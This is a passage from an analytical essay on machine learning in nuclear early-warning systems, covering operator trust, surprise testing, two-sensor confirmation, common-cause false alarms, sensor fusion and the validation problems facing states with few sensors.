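Operators can also trust a machine too little. According to Horowitz and colleagues, people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after a mistake. Some preferred human forecasters even after they had seen the algorithm do better. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. By their account, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

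In the example of attack warning, 99 of every 100 alarms in calm times are false, so an operator is right to learn to disbelieve them. In a crisis, the same alarm may be 91% likely to be true, but the operator still has the habit of disbelieving it. The operator may also trust the machine whenever it is silent and doubt it whenever it sounds an alarm. Both habits make a missed attack more likely.

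How much this matters depends on how harmful it would be to reject a real alarm or accept a false one. For a country whose weapons would mostly survive an attack, a sceptical crew is probably safer than a trusting one. A country that fears losing its whole arsenal may pressure its crews to accept doubtful alarms, and an evaluator who tested them without that pressure would overestimate how many false alarms they reject.

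### Raw data, stated uncertainty and surprise tests

Giving operators the raw data is the most obvious remedy. Falcone and colleagues imagine a sergeant who used to check each warning against his sensor's settings and raw output, until new machine-learning tools made the raw data inaccessible. He has less than two minutes to report. Access would let an operator like him form an independent view, and Kahn and colleagues cite research in favour of designs that encourage people to verify a machine's output themselves. They also warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

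But raw data help only people who can interpret them in time, and Horowitz and colleagues point out that this skill can fade when operators rely on automation. The evaluator can test whether the data help by replaying recorded false alarms to similar crews, giving the raw data to only some of them, and comparing how many alarms each group rejects.

Displaying the machine's uncertainty may help too. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was supposedly well tested, and 4.6% of the time when it was still in testing. Comparable civilians made almost no distinction. Trained people may therefore adjust their trust to what they learn about a system's testing, but this is useful only if the information is accurate. Petrov's screen showed the highest confidence in an attack that did not exist. A warning display could show a tested error rate for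 "a missile has been launched", but it would have to state that no such rate exists for "this is a nuclear attack".

Surprise tests come closest to solving the problem with drills. Airports use them by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. This lets supervisors measure how many weapons a screener misses, and it means screeners see weapons more often. A warning centre could likewise insert simulated attacks into the live data without telling the crew.

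A simulated attack might reach commanders as a real warning, as the training tape did in 1979. Suppose testers insert one simulated attack every 100 days, the crew accepts 99% of them as real, and a safeguard stops 99% of those before they reach commanders. About one every 27 years would still get through. The more careful crew in the example forwards one of the machine's false alarms about every 27 years, so the tests would double the number of false alarms that reach commanders. The safeguard could also mistake a real attack for a test and block the warning.

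Frequent tests would also change how operators interpret alarms. At one test every 100 days, they would see ten simulated attacks for each false alarm from the machine. They might start to assume that any alarm is a test and pass it on without much thought, which is the behaviour the tests were meant to detect.

Testers could reduce the danger by inserting only harmless-looking single launches, to see whether operators overlook them, and by running simulated attacks only on consoles disconnected from the live network. But the operators at those consoles would know they were being tested. The military could also suspend surprise tests during a crisis, when mistaking a test for an attack would be most dangerous. Crews would then know that an alarm was not a test, and nobody would have measured how they behave with that knowledge.

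## Confirming a warning with a second, independent sensor

Under dual phenomenology, a crew that doubts an alarm can wait to see whether a different kind of sensor confirms it. How well this works depends on whether the two sensors err independently.

### Why a satellite and a radar make a good pair

Infrared satellites and radars tend to go wrong for different reasons. The sunlight that caused the Soviet satellite system's false alarm in 1983 was bright in the infrared, but sunlit clouds don't return radar echoes like those of five warheads coasting through space. The moon, whose strong echo caused a radar false alarm in 1960, had no rocket plume for a satellite to detect. The two sensors also observe a missile at different times, so a reflection lasting only a few minutes will usually be gone before a radar could detect any warheads.

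Barrett and colleagues describe American procedures in which a satellite report confirmed by one radar gave low confidence in an attack, and confirmation by more than one separate radar gave high confidence. A second radar protects against a fault at one station, such as the test equipment that caused alarms at Thule. It adds less than the first radar did because both work on the same physics, so the rising moon can cause a false alarm at both.

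Waiting for confirmation uses up time. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers* distinguishes launch on warning from launch under attack. Under the latter, leaders still fire before the attack can disable their command system, but they first require reports from more independent sensors. Barrett and colleagues adapted estimates of the time each posture leaves for a decision. Against intercontinental missiles, American leaders would most likely have about 20 minutes under launch on warning and 15 under launch under attack. Against missiles from submarines, they would have about three minutes under launch on warning and practically none under launch under attack. The intercontinental estimates are longer than the ten minutes in the earlier timeline, but the five-minute difference between them suggests roughly how much time confirmation takes.

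A second sensor is not always available, either. Hayes reports that the 2011 instruction rated infrared and radar coverage separately, and that a system counted as "green" if it covered at least 75% of the area from which a threat might come. If each covered 75%, both might cover as little as half. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, point out that cruise missiles and bombers have weak infrared signatures, which makes it hard for satellites to provide one of the two reports the rule requires.

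### How much agreement is worth

In the earlier example, the chance of an attack was 1 in 100,000 per day, and a single sensor detected 99% of attacks and raised one false alarm per 1,000 days. About 1% of its alarms were real. Suppose the country instead has a satellite system and a radar network, each with those error rates, and we count only the days when both raise an alarm.

Over a million days, the satellites raise about 1,000 false alarms. If the radars' errors are independent of the satellites', the radars also raise a false alarm on one in 1,000 of those days, which leaves one joint false alarm. Both systems detect 98% of attacks (0.99 × 0.99), or 9.8 of the ten expected in that time. A joint alarm is therefore true in 9.8 of 10.8 cases, or about 91%:

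0.00001 × 0.99² ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99² + 0.99999 × 0.001²) ≈ 0.91

This is an enormous improvement for two such ordinary sensors, but it depends on multiplying 0.001 by 0.001, which is valid only if the errors are independent. A common-cause failure is one fault or event that makes supposedly independent sensors err together. If *c* is the share of each sensor's false alarms that come from such a cause, the chance of a joint false alarm per day is

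0.001 × *c* + (0.001 × (1 − *c*))².

With *c* at one-tenth, the first term gives 100 joint false alarms in a million days, and the second adds less than one. Of about 111 joint alarms, 9.8 are then true, or about 9%. Each sensor is as accurate as before, and nine-tenths of its false alarms are still unrelated to the other's.

Counting any two alarms on the same day as joint is a simplification. In a real attack, the radars should detect the warheads roughly ten minutes after the satellites detect the plumes, so a system could require the radar alarm to fall within a particular ten-minute window. Chance coincidences would then be 144 times rarer than under the same-day rule. The table shows how much this helps.

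| Share of false alarms with a shared cause | Joint alarms that are true, same day | Joint alarms that are true, ten-minute window |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% | 9% |

The shorter window removes coincidences, but it doesn't remove false alarms with a shared cause if that cause sets off the two alarms at the right interval. A software fault that set off both alarms at the same moment ought to look suspicious, because radars can't detect warheads that early. But a replayed training exercise or a real rocket would reproduce the interval correctly.

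Requiring agreement also doubles the share of missed attacks, from 1% to 2%. *Bolt Out of the Blue*, a War on the Rocks article about American sensors for nuclear explosions, describes the same effect, which insiders call "the silent sensor syndrome". If ground software waits for several sensors to agree before it reports an explosion, it is less likely to report one.

### How two sensors come to share an error

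Software is probably the most obvious thing for sensors to share. A program must combine the satellite and radar data to decide whether a radar track belongs to the missile whose plume the satellite detected. A fault in that program, or in anything after it, can distort the data from both sensors. Barrett's example of a false alarm that arises outside both sensor systems, where dual phenomenology offers no protection, is the one caused by a faulty chip in June 1980. In that case, officers could still check directly with the sensor sites.

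Two classifiers can also make the same mistake because their training data share a source. Engineers might train one on simulated infrared records and the other on simulated radar records, but generate both sets from the same attack plans. If every simulated attack contains more than 100 missiles and no harmless event does, both classifiers may learn to treat any launch of more than 100 missiles as a nuclear attack. A conventional salvo of that size would then set off both alarms, even though the classifiers share no code or sensor.

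Communication links can make one report look like two. The 2011 instruction describes a system that sends each message over a fast path and again over a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack. Software at the receiving end deletes the second copy. The instruction also uses the term "double release" for sending out a single missile event under two track numbers. An officer who receives two messages therefore has to know that they came from two sensors before treating one as confirmation of the other.

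Cueing uses one sensor's report to direct another's search. A radar that concentrates on a small patch of sky can detect fainter objects there, but the software may also accept weaker evidence in that patch. If a satellite alarm raised the chance of a false radar confirmation from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, there would be about 100 joint false alarms in a million days. A joint alarm would again be only 9% likely to be true, even with both sensors working properly.

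The hardest case is a real event that people or software misread. Barrett's examples are the spread of ballistic missiles to more countries and American plans to put conventional warheads on converted intercontinental missiles. The plume and the trajectory would be real, so the satellite and the radar would both report them correctly. More sensors of either kind would only increase certainty that a missile was flying. Dual phenomenology can help confirm that a missile was launched and where it will land, but not that it carries a nuclear warhead or is part of an attack.

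A different pair of sensors could show whether a missile carries a nuclear warhead. War on the Rocks describes combining infrared tracks with data from sensors that detect nuclear explosions, but these sensors can confirm a warhead only after it explodes, which is too late for launch on warning.

### What sensor fusion gains and loses

Machine learning makes it tempting to stop checking the satellite and radar data separately. A model that combines them into a single score can remove the safeguard of independent confirmation without anyone deciding to give it up.

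Suppose a fused model raises the alarm when the combined evidence multiplies the odds of an attack by a million. Two sensors that each contribute a factor of 1,000 are enough. But a satellite reading to which the model assigns a factor of 100 million is also enough when the radars detect nothing, because the lack of a detection by radars that detect 99% of attacks only divides the odds by about 100. A rule that required both sensors would block the second alarm. The fused score is the same in both cases, so an officer who sees only the score can't tell whether both sensors detected an attack or only one did.

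Richter and Tom, who studied Chinese research on missile warning, argue that fusing sensor data into a single verdict can make it harder to trace a detection back to separate sensors. They expect that operators with minutes to decide may rely on a confident fused verdict instead of checking whether two independent assessments agree.

The case for fusion is still strong. Richter and Tom acknowledge that it can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor, keep working if a sensor fails and speed up detection. For example, averaging two independent, equally noisy position estimates reduces the typical error by about 30%. Combining a faint missile plume with a faint radar echo can also reveal an attack when neither would be enough for an alarm by itself. Fusion can also prevent double counting. An unnamed Pentagon official told the trade site Warrior Maven that uncoordinated radars might report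 12 missiles when they were all tracking the same one from different angles.

In principle, a well-calibrated fused model should never do worse than the two-sensor rule, because it uses everything the rule uses and more. For instance, it can let a strong enough satellite reading outweigh a radar that detects nothing. But calibrating it requires knowing how often the sensors err together. If the model in the example treated the sensors' errors as independent when a tenth of false alarms had a shared cause, it would display 91% for alarms that were true 9% of the time. The two-sensor rule would give equally poor alarms in that situation, but it would attach no number to them and would leave two separate reports for someone to question.

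A warning centre can use fusion to track missiles and still require separate verdicts before anyone treats an attack as confirmed. If fused data is only advisory, Richter and Tom regard that as a sign that dual phenomenology is in use. Hays wants fusion software to filter out false alarms "while preserving corroborated indications from independent sensors". He leaves open how anyone could certify a system for nuclear use when machine learning does the fusion and the cueing.

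### Checking for independence

An evaluator can first check that each sensor has its own classifier, trained on its own data. Richter and Tom list separate assessments for each type of sensor among the signs of a working two-sensor rule. The evaluator should also ask where each training set came from, including which simulator and intelligence estimates were used to produce it. A simple test is to disconnect the radar data and rerun the satellite classifier on the same records. If any of its outputs change, it was using the radar data.

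Next, the evaluator can trace each report from the sensor to the display and list every computer, link and person that both reports pass through. Hayes notes that the same satellites and ground stations serve both regional warning and warning of an attack on North America, so one misconfigured station can affect both. The crews can also influence each other. A radar crew that already knows about a satellite alarm may interpret a doubtful echo as a warhead, so it is better for each crew to report before it hears from the other.

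Serious false alarms are too rare for past errors to show whether the sensors tend to fail together. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985) counts six at NORAD from 1978 to 1980, an unusually bad period. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 1% of a sensor's false alarms have a shared cause would take 300 false alarms, none of them with a shared cause. At one false alarm per 1,000 days, that is about 820 years. Even a 1% share would leave joint alarms more likely false than true, as the table shows.

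Near misses are more common than false alarms, so they are more useful for testing whether two sensors are independent. Suppose that in 50,000 ten-minute periods, or nearly a year, the satellite software came close to an alarm in 1,000 periods and the radar software in 500. If the two were independent, both should have come close in about 1,000 × 500 ÷ 50,000 = 10 periods. If there were 100 such periods, something connects the two systems, and the evaluator can examine those periods to find out what. Finding only ten would suggest that everyday disturbances don't tend to affect both systems at once, but serious false alarms may have different causes.

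In fault injection, engineers deliberately break one part of a system and observe what else goes wrong. The earlier test with simulated attacks is an example. When engineers insert an attack into the satellite data alone, the radar result should not change. On a copy of the system with no connection to the live network, they can also corrupt something the two chains share, such as the clock or the catalogue of known satellites. If both chains then report an attack, the engineers have found a common cause. For a fused model, the most revealing test is to blank out one sensor. If the model still reports an attack, a single sensor can trigger the alarm, even if the written procedure requires two.

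Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposes a further check in which an algorithm trained on past false alerts would look for evidence that an alarm is wrong. Like any model trained on those records, it would help mainly against known causes of false alarms. It would be an independent check only if it received its data by a separate route.

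### Why independence during an attack remains unknown

All these checks use ordinary days, test launches or faults that engineers have thought of. A real attack would itself be a common cause of errors in both sensors. The enemy could jam the radars, interfere with the satellites and break into the communication links at the same time. High-altitude nuclear explosions could also disturb both types of sensor at once. Nobody can calculate how strongly the sensors' errors would be correlated in those conditions, because that would require records from many attacks.

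The unknown correlation between the sensors' misses matters most when neither sensor gives a warning. If each sensor misses 1% of attacks and the misses are independent, both will miss the same attack once in 10,000 attacks. If they always miss the same ones, both will miss one attack in 100. The correlation hardly affects how often the two-sensor rule detects an attack, since both sensors would still detect 98% to 99% of attacks. But that assumes each sensor detects 99%, which no one has been able to test either.

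A crisis could also weaken the check before any attack began. Barrett imagines a Russian satellite that detects flares near American missile fields, perhaps from burning gas or sunlit cloud, and is then destroyed by a piece of debris. The radar that should check the report has been failing reliability tests. The operators therefore have no reliable second reading, and under the crisis rules described earlier, the loss of the satellite could itself count as a sign of attack.

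Confirmation would be very valuable if the sensors behaved in a crisis as they do in peacetime. With a 1% chance of attack per day, a joint alarm in the example would be about 99% likely to be true, even if a tenth of false alarms had a shared cause. But if tension led each sensor to raise a false alarm every ten days, and half of those came from a shared cause such as a conventional missile war, a joint alarm would be about 16% likely to be true.

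## Applying these checks to states with few sensors

The United States can check whether its satellites and radars tend to be wrong at the same time because it has many of both. Most other nuclear-armed states have fewer sensors, and some may have only one kind of sensor covering a given threat. Their evaluators would need the same evidence as American evaluators but would have less of it.

### What five states can detect

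Russia's network comes closest to the American one. *Early warning*, a survey of Russia's strategic defences, lists 15 operational warning radars at 11 stations, one of them in Belarus. The true number may be lower. Ukrainian drones attacked the station at Armavir, in southern Russia, on May 23, 2024 and appear to have damaged both of its radars. As of August 2026, it was not publicly known whether they were operating again. The radar at Orsk was reportedly attacked three days after Armavir, but it is unclear whether it was damaged. An old radar at Olenegorsk, the station that tracked the Norwegian rocket in 1995, may no longer operate either. If all four radars are out of service, Russia has 11 working ones.

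The state of Russia's satellites is even less certain. Russia has launched six of a planned ten warning satellites since 2015. Verkkouutiset's *Venäjän ydinohjusten varoitusjärjestelmä kiertoradalla ei enää toimi* reports Pavel Podvig's conclusion that only one still worked at the end of 2025, because the others seemed to have stopped making the small orbit corrections that keep a working satellite in place. Other observers objected that these satellites don't need to hold their orbits as precisely as the older type. They also noticed that four had begun to shift west at the same time, which suggests a planned manoeuvre. *Early warning* now lists four that may have been operational in January 2026. Four should be able to watch all likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably take all ten.

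Podvig thinks that losing the satellites would matter less to Russia than to the United States, because Russia also has ground stations. According to Verkkouutiset, a Russian defence ministry source said in 2015 that satellites would detect a launch only a minute before a ground radar did. If so, losing the satellites would reduce warning time only slightly, but it would make an attack harder to confirm. Russian officers could compare one radar only with another, and both would be open to the same kinds of false echo.

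China has the hardware for two-sensor confirmation. Richter and Tom cite a December 2025 Pentagon assessment that China uses several large radar stations and infrared satellites to detect intercontinental missiles, so that it can fire back before the first warhead explodes. They think China probably has no rule requiring both kinds of sensor to agree. Chinese military researchers write mostly about technical ways to reduce false alarms, including machine learning that fuses data from many sensors, and they strongly emphasize speed. The director of one Rocket Force research office won praise for removing security measures that had slowed command and control. In a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical texts on AI, the main worry was missed attacks, whereas American analysts worried more about false alarms.

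Some evidence points the other way. In 2021 a writer in the Chinese military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. Richter and Tom think it unlikely that China has such a system, and they concede that, because of secrecy, they can't be highly confident about the two-sensor rule. Sensor-fusion research is compatible with such a rule, as long as the fused verdict is only advisory. The conclusion therefore depends largely on what published Chinese writing leaves out, which is fairly weak evidence about a procedure that any government would keep secret.

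India and Pakistan have much less time than either. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* puts the flight time of a missile between them at five to ten minutes. A rough calculation agrees. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the earth, a missile on the most efficient path over a distance R takes

t = √(2R ÷ g),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For 700 kilometres, about the distance from Delhi to Islamabad, that gives a little over six minutes.

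Pakistan's satellites can't provide a warning in that time. In The Week's *Built to watch India* (2026), an Indian expert estimates that Pakistan's six satellites, together with Chinese ones, can photograph Indian territory about once every 48 hours. Even if each pass lasted ten minutes, the satellites would be overhead only about 0.3% of the time. They might reveal preparations for a launch, but they would almost certainly miss the launch itself.

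That leaves radar, which has trouble detecting distant low-flying missiles because of the earth's curvature. A radar can detect an object at most about 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres away, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the object in metres. An antenna 20 metres up can detect a cruise missile flying at 50 metres only within about 47 kilometres. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers that distance in about three minutes, and India's supersonic BrahMos covers it in less than one. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May*, India fired BrahMos and other cruise missiles at Pakistan for the first time in May 2025.

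A radar on an aircraft at 9,000 metres could detect the same missile from more than 400 kilometres away. Pakistan has such aircraft, and Asia Times reports that it combined their data with ground radar data in the May 2025 war. But an aircraft can't stay in the air indefinitely, and adding its radar to ground radar doesn't provide a second kind of sensor.

India's best-documented long-range system is the Russian-made S-400, an air-defence weapon built to shoot down targets. ORF's *Air Defence Mechanisms* (2025), an Indian primer, gives its range as up to 400 kilometres. It is not established whether India also has warning satellites or longer-range radars.

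North Korea put a reconnaissance satellite into orbit in November 2023, probably with Russian help, according to South Korean intelligence officials quoted by The Korea Times (2023). A reconnaissance satellite takes pictures and cannot replace one that monitors continuously for missile plumes. 38 North's *Developments of North Korea’s Land-based Air Defense Systems* (2024) lists the weapons that South Korea, the United States and possibly Japan could use against North Korea, including short-range ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones. It adds that mountains further limit how far away radars can detect low-flying objects.

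The warning time could be very short. CSIS, an American think tank, has identified a North Korean missile base at Yongnim, 242 kilometres north of the demilitarised zone. By the formula above, a ballistic missile fired from just south of the zone could reach the base in under four minutes. A South Korean missile would carry a conventional warhead, because South Korea has no nuclear weapons. A North Korean classifier could therefore correctly detect that missiles were about to hit the country's nuclear forces but wrongly classify the attack as nuclear.

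The table puts the five states side by side. "Not established" should not be read as "none".

| State | Warning satellites | Long-range warning radars | Known or likely gaps | Missile flight time | Two kinds of sensor on the same threat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Six launched, one to four working (estimate) | 11 to 15 working (estimate) | The area covered from Armavir, if its radars are still out | About 30 minutes from US silos, less from submarines | Only if enough satellites work |
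| China | Infrared satellites, number not established | Several large stations | Cruise missiles and stealth aircraft | About 30 minutes from US silos (estimate), less from submarines | Yes for ballistic missiles, but probably no rule that both must agree |
| India | Not established | Not established beyond the S-400's 400 km | Low-flying missiles | 5 to 10 minutes from Pakistan | Not established |
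| Pakistan | Not established; photographs about every 48 hours | Not established; has ground and airborne radars | Low-flying missiles when no radar aircraft is up | 5 to 10 minutes from India | Not established |
| North Korea | Not established; one reconnaissance satellite launched in 2023 | Not established | Low-flying missiles, especially in mountains | Under 4 minutes from the South (estimate) | Not established |

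### How a thin network weakens each test

A state with few sensors records few launches. In 2019 Vladimir Putin said that Russia's new satellites had helped it track more than 150 launches in three years, according to Verkkouutiset. If software replayed 150 launches and missed none, its evaluator could claim with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that it misses fewer than 2%. If a state's radars had recorded ten launches and its software missed none, the evaluator could claim only that it misses fewer than 26%. Similarly, if a new network had run for two years without a false alarm, its evaluator could claim only that it would average no more than one about every eight months.

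War adds only a narrow set of records. In May 2025 Pakistan fired conventional short-range ballistic missiles at India for the first time, so Indian radars presumably recorded real attacks by a neighbour India worries about. Those records cover four days in one season and only a few types of missile. They would help to test whether software detects a launch and whether it misclassifies a conventional strike as nuclear.

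Records also need labels, and a second sensor helps to supply them. When an American satellite reports a launch, an evaluator can often check radar data afterwards to see whether one took place. A state with only radar has to rely on public announcements, foreign reports or the judgement of the crew on duty. If the crew mistook a falling rocket body for a missile and nobody corrected the record, the software would learn the mistake and the test would count it as a correct answer.

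South Korea and Japan have no nuclear weapons, but their experience shows that identifying missiles without satellites is hard even for rich countries with modern radars. Carnegie Endowment (2023) reports that they rely on land- and sea-based radars, supplemented by limited information from other sources and by data that the United States chooses to share. On several occasions they have struggled to work out in real time what kind of missile North Korea had launched. Real launches can be used to check that kind of identification, which comes before any judgment about whether a launch is part of a nuclear attack.

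Simulated attack data will also be worse. The Carnegie Endowment notes that American intelligence has learned a great deal about North Korea's missiles from its infrared satellites. North Korea has no known way to do the same, so its engineers would have to guess at the plumes and burn times of American missiles from photographs and published figures. In the earlier formula for simulated tests, a poorer simulator means a smaller *q*, the share of possible attacks it represents well. Suppose the software detects 99% of well-represented attacks and 20% of the rest. If *q* falls from 80% to 40%, the real detection rate falls from about 83% to 52%, while the score on simulated attacks stays at 99%.

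New weapons make *q* even smaller. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* describes Pakistan's Ababeel missile, which releases several warheads on separate paths. Indian software trained on single-warhead missiles might mistake one Ababeel for a salvo. India could reduce this risk by training the software on simulated missiles with several warheads, but it would have to guess how many warheads each missile carries and how far apart they fly.

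An enemy can cause a false alarm more easily when there is only one kind of sensor to fool. If a trick had a 10% chance of fooling each of two sensors, independently, it would fool both only 1% of the time. Hiding an attack is also easier. Russia probably still had several other stations after the damage at Armavir, whereas a country with one warning radar could lose all its warning to a few drones. Armavir also shows that a warning radar can stop sending data during a conventional war without a nuclear attack following, so software or a crew that treated the lost data as a sign of nuclear attack would have been wrong.

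Operators in India and Pakistan would have even less time than American ones to trace an odd report to its source, because a missile could reach Delhi or Islamabad in five to ten minutes. In the American timeline, the assessment and the conference call took three minutes, and missile crews needed about five more to fire. The total is about eight minutes even if a radar detects the missile at the moment of launch. A leader in Delhi or Islamabad following the same procedure would have at most two minutes to decide, and for the shorter flights any order to fire would come too late.

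The worst problem for a state with only one kind of sensor is that it cannot confirm an alarm with a second, independent sensor. In the earlier example, such confirmation raised the share of true alarms from 1% to 91%. Without it, the share stays at 1%, and reaching 91% would require a single sensor with about a thousandth as many false alarms. The state also could not run the tests for independence, because it has no second kind of sensor to compare with the first.

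One advantage of a small network is that an evaluator can trace every link, and a red team can attack every part, far more quickly than in a network of 300 sensors. This makes equipment faults easier to find, but it does not add to the record of launches and false alarms.

### Why borrowed data and foreign software transfer poorly

A government with few records might borrow them from an ally or buy software that someone else has already tested. But a classifier learns from numbers that depend on the sensor as well as the missile.

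Suppose a radar measures an object's position every 10 seconds with a typical error of 100 metres, and software estimates acceleration from three successive positions. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the acceleration is

√6 × 100 ÷ 10² ≈ 2.4 metres per second squared.

A rocket under power accelerates at tens of metres per second squared, so it stands out clearly. Another country might buy the software and connect it to a radar that is just as accurate but measures every two seconds. The same calculation would then have a typical error of √6 × 100 ÷ 2², or about 61 metres per second squared, and harmless objects would often seem to accelerate like rockets. The buyer's engineers could fix this by averaging over more readings, but that would change the input, and the seller's test results would no longer describe the buyer's system.

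Transfer can fail even within one country. Russia's older warning satellites detected missiles against the dark background of space, near the edge of the earth. The new ones apparently look down, so clouds, fires and reflected sunlight lie behind the missile's plume. A classifier trained on decades of records from the older satellites would learn little about how to distinguish a plume from that background.

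The seller's archive may also contain the wrong events for the buyer. American software has learned from the missiles that American satellites detect, so it has had the most examples of those that fly most often. Pakistan would need software that can recognise Indian missiles on paths of a few hundred kilometres, over South Asian weather. In the French radar experiments, a classifier trained on one version of a tank was much worse at recognising other versions, even with the same radar. The buyer would also have to trust the seller not to have hidden anything in the code.

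Equipment from different countries can work together. The Modern War Institute at West Point mentions circumstantial evidence that Pakistan's Swedish-made radar aircraft worked effectively with its Chinese fighters in May 2025. If so, engineers had found a way to pass tracks between the two systems, but this does not show whether a classifier trained on one sensor's tracks will classify another's correctly.

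Borrowing an ally's current warnings, as South Korea and Japan do, is more promising than borrowing its old data or its software. A report from an American infrared satellite gives a radar operator in Seoul information from a second kind of sensor, which South Korea could not afford to build. But the United States shares its warnings voluntarily, and an ally may send a finished judgement without the data behind it. Without that data, an evaluator can't find out what the ally's software filtered out, or whether the same intelligence estimate influenced both countries' results. An ally might also hold back a warning in a crisis if it feared what the recipient would do with it. An evaluator should therefore test the system with and without the borrowed data, and treat the result without it as the one the government can rely on.

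### Whether insecure states will automate anyway

The states with the weakest evidence may be the most tempted to automate without adequate evidence. Horowitz and colleagues argued in 2019 that a country confident in its second-strike force has little to gain from risky automation. A country that fears losing its weapons in a first strike may value speed more and worry less about accidents, and it might automate early warning. Such a country considers a missed attack relatively worse, so under the cost rule it acts on weaker evidence.

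Seven years later Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, named North Korea "or even Pakistan" as countries that might be relatively more tempted. He adds that an autocrat who distrusts his own officers may like the idea of a machine that can't disobey and fewer people between himself and the weapons.

If software cut one minute from the assessment, a leader with two minutes to decide would have three. The same minute would hardly matter over a half-hour missile flight. The argument therefore has some merit. Insecure states may well accept more risk, but it doesn't follow that they will accept it in attack warning.

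A Soviet system called Perimeter is a good example of an alternative. Accounts of it differ, and some former officials say it never entered service. As Horowitz and colleagues describe it, leaders would switch it on in a crisis, and a network of light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors would then listen for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the General Staff, it would wait for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, then pass the authority to launch to officers in a bunker. Former Soviet officers said that its purpose was to take the pressure off leaders who might otherwise fire on an ambiguous warning. The Soviet government apparently feared for its ability to retaliate, and the automation it chose made launch on warning less necessary. (It was hardly safe, since it could have moved the decision to a few officers in a bunker on the strength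 of a sensor error.)

Mobile and hidden weapons serve the same purpose without the automation. CSIS counts roughly 15 to 20 missile bases that North Korea has never declared, some of which may be abandoned. An attacker who finds a mobile launcher must still track it, send its position to a weapon and hit it before it moves. To disarm the country, the attacker must do this for all the launchers at about the same time. Horowitz doubts that AI will make this easy, though he acknowledges that better surveillance could undermine a country's confidence in such forces. If enough weapons are likely to survive, the government can wait before retaliating. It might still want quick warning to disperse its launchers, and software with a high false alarm rate could be good enough for that.

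Pakistan may not be able to launch on warning. CISS (2026), a Pakistani research institute, says that Pakistan stores its warheads separately from its missiles and would need days or weeks to launch. If so, a ten-minute warning would be too short for Pakistan to launch before the attack arrived, however accurate the classifier was. But the institute has an interest in presenting Pakistan's posture as more relaxed than India's. Its description is also hard to reconcile with *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia*, which reports that Pakistan has nuclear-capable cruise missiles on submarines, since a submarine at sea could launch a nuclear strike only if the warheads were already on board. CISS places North Korea with India, France and Britain among states that keep some weapons ready to fire within minutes or hours, and gives only Russia and the United States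 as examples of launch on warning.

Russia doesn't fit the argument neatly either. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that about 704 of Russia's 1,796 deployed strategic warheads are on submarine-launched missiles, which are hard to destroy when the submarines are at sea. Russia still relies on launch on warning, so a large second-strike force evidently doesn't stop a government from keeping its weapons ready to launch quickly. Habit and fear of losing the silo-based missiles may matter as much as fear of being disarmed.

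Leaders also want to control their nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks this makes most governments reluctant to hand decisions to a machine, and it should make a dictator especially reluctant. But a dictator who distrusts military officers might also welcome automation. A system that sends its verdict straight to the leader, who then decides what to do, could satisfy both wishes. Evaluators should look out for this design in particular, because it keeps a human in the loop but removes the crew who might have recognised a false alarm.

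The shortage of data should also deter weaker states from relying on machine learning, but it will do so only if their governments understand what is missing. Horowitz reports that doubts about whether anyone can fully validate AI are already a key obstacle to its adoption in the US military, which has far more records than any of these states. He also says that people tend to overrate a new technology at first. A leader who doesn't know the rule of three may see a small network that has raised no false alarm in two years as a success, although that record is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 1.5 false alarms a year.

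Hardly any of this has been tested against events. Horowitz writes that there is "only nascent evidence, at best" of how militaries will bring AI into their nuclear systems. The documented activity is mostly Chinese and Russian. Richter and Tom cite studies by researchers linked to the Chinese military that use AI to recognise ballistic missiles from fused sensor data, which shows research interest but not deployment. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Russia opened a defence control centre in Moscow in 2014 that fuses information for conventional and nuclear operations, and has invested in AI partly to analyse such data. Neither example proves that a trained model judges whether an attack is under way. For North Korea, Pakistan and India, there appears to be no public evidence of machine learning in nuclear attack warning. The idea that they would be tempted to use it is inferred from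 their vulnerability, and their secrecy makes it hard to confirm or rule out.

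## Comparing a case that can be validated: seismic detection of nuclear tests

Detecting secret nuclear tests is much like detecting a nuclear attack. Seismologists search a constant stream of sensor data for an extremely rare event that a government may be trying to hide. Their software also makes mistakes, but evaluators can measure most of them.

### How an explosion differs from an earthquake

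The simplest clues are location and depth. An event 100 kilometres down must be an earthquake, because nobody can put a bomb there. *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) uses a week of records in which expert analysts placed 144 of 832 events at depths of 100 kilometres or more and 595 at the surface. Depth alone therefore cannot distinguish earthquakes from explosions for most events.

Seismologists distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes by comparing two kinds of waves. P waves, or compressional waves, squeeze and stretch the rock in the direction they travel, and they arrive first. S waves, or shear waves, shake it from side to side. An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, which produces strong P waves and weaker S waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces strong S waves. If the P waves recorded at a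 station are twice as strong as the S waves for one event and a quarter as strong for another, the P/S ratios are 2 and 0.25, and the first event is more likely to be an explosion. Rock along the way weakens the two kinds of waves differently, so seismologists have to correct the ratio for the path.

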